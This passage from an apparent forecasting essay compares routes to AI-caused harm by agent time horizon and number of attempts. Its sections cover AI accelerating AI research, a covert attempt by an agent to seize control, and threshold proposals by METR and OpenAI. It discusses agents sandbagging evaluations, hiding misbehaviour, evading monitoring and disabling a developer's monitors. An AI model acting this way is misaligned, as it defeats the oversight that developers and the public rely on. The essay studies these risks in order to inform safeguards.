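Nobody has measured these monthly rates for agents operating outside controlled tests. Tests in which an agent runs a simulated shop measure how much money the agent makes, but they don't include investigators. A useful test would also have to record what happens to the agent's second copy after defenders catch the first.

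### AI that speeds up AI research

Research can succeed despite many failed attempts. A company can run thousands of experiments and discard those that don't work, paying only for the computers and the time people spend checking. The longest indivisible part may be developing one difficult idea over weeks or months, but agents can still speed up the project if people do that part.

The work that people still have to do limits how much agents can speed up research. If people do a share f of the work and agents do the rest instantly, research becomes at most 1/f times as fast. This is why METR thought that checking code would rule out a tenfold speed-up. If agents are instead ten times as fast as people, research takes f + (1 − f)/10 of the original time. People can then do at most 44% of the work if the pace is to double, 11% if it is to reach OpenAI's fivefold increase, and none if it is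 to increase tenfold.

So a doubling is possible with agents that fail often and need a lot of help. That makes METR's objection to Anthropic's February report important, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were indeed improving about twice as fast as before. A time horizon cannot be converted directly into a speed-up. Kwa explains in a note for METR that this would also require knowing how long people working with an agent spend giving instructions, waiting, checking and writing their own code, which takes much richer records, such as screen recordings.

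OpenAI worries that faster research, though not itself a catastrophe, would produce new abilities faster than its oversight could adapt. The tolerable acceleration therefore depends on how long safety work takes. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that requiring a fivefold pace sustained for several months would trigger the Critical level too late. Six months at that pace would produce two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate, which the essay rounds up to about three.

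### A single covert attempt to seize control

An agent that tried to take control from its developer might get only one chance. Running more copies would not help much if one failure led the developer to search for similar behaviour elsewhere. The plan might also include a long part that the agent could not divide or rehearse, such as deceiving particular people for months. Horizon and reliability both limit this route, because the agent has to be good enough at the whole plan on its first attempt.

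An agent usually has enough time, because it could wait if it judged its chances to be poor, unless its developer was about to replace it. The absence of attempts so far is therefore weak evidence of what agents could do. In June 2026, METR thought limited ability was still a more important barrier than good intentions. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, but warned that if later models seemed to misbehave less, they might have learned to hide it.

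A low measured horizon is weak evidence here, because a model with a plan might deliberately do badly in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

Even if each agent gets only one attempt, many agents can make many attempts between them. If twenty models from different companies each made one attempt with an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. A failed attempt would make later ones harder if it became public, but if the company involved kept it secret, only that company would be better protected.

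### The routes side by side

The table marks an entry E (evidence) if a test or an incident supports it, and J (judgment) otherwise. Even the E entries are based on a few cases.

| Route | Longest indivisible part | Attempts possible | Cost of a failure | Is time short? | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on many targets | One break-in, about 20 hours of human work in AISI's test (E) | Thousands (E) | Usually one target (J) | Yes, once defenders share a warning (E) | How many systems the attack reaches before a common repair (J) |
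| Self-sustaining agent | Perhaps a few days, such as moving to new computers (J) | Many, across copies (J) | One copy, or all if they are easy to recognise (J) | Bills and investigators set repeated deadlines (J) | Whether copies multiply faster than people remove them (J) |
| Faster AI research | One hard idea, perhaps weeks or months (J) | Thousands (E) | Computing and checking (E) | No fixed deadline, but a faster pace leaves less time for safety work (J) | How much work people still have to do (J) |
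| Covert attempt to seize control | Unknown, possibly months (J) | Perhaps one per agent (J) | The whole plan (J) | Rarely, since the agent can wait (J) | Reliability on the whole plan (J) |

The entries in the last column are all judgments because evaluators have done far more to measure what agents can do than to measure how quickly people would find and remove them.

### Two imagined agents

An agent's horizon alone is a limited measure of how much harm it could do. Suppose agent A has a 50% horizon of 40 hours but only one attempt, while agent B has a horizon of 4 hours and can make 1,000 attempts without anyone noticing. A is ten times as capable when judged by horizon, but that measure leaves out the number of attempts each agent can make.

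The result depends on the length of the project and on whether B's attempts are independent. The table gives each agent's chance of completing one project. The columns headed "gradual" use METR's curve with a slope of 0.86, and those headed "sharp" use a Weibull curve with a k of 2.5, as for a single kind of project in Zhao's work. Both treat the attempts as independent.

| Human time for the project | A, gradual | B, gradual | A, sharp | B, sharp |
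|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 80% | nearly 100% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10 hours | 77% | nearly 100% | 98% | 65% |
| 20 hours | 64% | nearly 100% | 88% | nearly 0% |
| 40 hours | 50% | nearly 100% | 50% | nearly 0% |
| 160 hours | 23% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

If the success rate falls gradually as projects get longer and attempts are independent, B is more dangerous at every length. If it falls sharply, a thousand attempts let B complete projects of up to about 10 hours, but no longer. Which case applies probably varies with the project. An attacker who could choose among many projects might find a 40-hour one that B can complete, while an attacker who needed one particular project might find that B never completes it.

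METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an example of how much selection can add. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best tested agent on each task. It was about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warns that this figure is biased upwards, because the best agent on each task may have been lucky or cheated. An attacker who can recognise a success would also benefit from luck, but not from cheating.

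Which agent could do more harm also depends on the kind of harm. If B attacked 1,000 separate targets that would each take a person 4 hours to break into, it would get into about 500 on average, whether or not the attempts were independent. A would get into one at most. But a 40-hour plan to disable a developer's monitoring would allow either agent only one attempt, because a single failure would end it. A would succeed half the time, and B would succeed 12% of the time or almost never.

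No single number can rank these agents for every route. Even the task-length horizon and the number of attempts together are not enough, because two evaluators who agree on both could disagree completely about agent B's chances on a 40-hour project. They would also need to know how B does on repeated runs of that project and what defenders would do in the meantime.

### A single number as an early warning

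Growing horizons may still indicate that all the routes are becoming easier, even though horizon length cannot be used to rank them. If B's horizon doubled and nothing else changed, B would be more dangerous whichever curve was right. Horizons have also grown steadily enough to forecast. Kwa expected them to reach one month of work around 2030, but a horizon of one working week in late 2026 that doubled every 131 days would reach a month in the autumn of 2027.

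*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that companies halt development when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper that a leading conference would accept. The essay describes the two-month figure as somewhat arbitrary. Its main point is that a company should commit in advance to a number that outsiders measure, because terms such as "generational improvement" leave OpenAI to decide for itself whether it has crossed the line. The essay was written in the hope of having about two years to prepare, but on the faster trend the horizon would grow from a working week to two months in about 13 months.

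GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either far below two months (about 334 working hours) or possibly above it, depending on how METR treated cheating. A company with billions of dollars at stake would argue for the lower figure. An independent evaluator does not fully solve this problem, since OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

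Two months would also have been far too late for cyberattacks, since OpenAI classed Astra as Critical when the best horizons were nearer a week. The signal would work better if it were set lower and triggered further tests instead of a halt. For example, a company whose agent reached a horizon of a day or two could be required to measure how the agent does on repeated runs, whether it can attack hardened systems and how soon monitors catch it. A false alarm would then lead only to some extra testing, so a two- or threefold margin of error would be tolerable.

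Other single numbers also have problems. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to pass certain limits until they had better ways to monitor their models. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other measurements. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that perplexity per token is not comparable between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the figure for each token and would make them look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Measuring the error per character would remove that difference, but it would not show what a model could do at the limit. Pachocki writes that he does not know which capabilities the next stretch of progress will bring.
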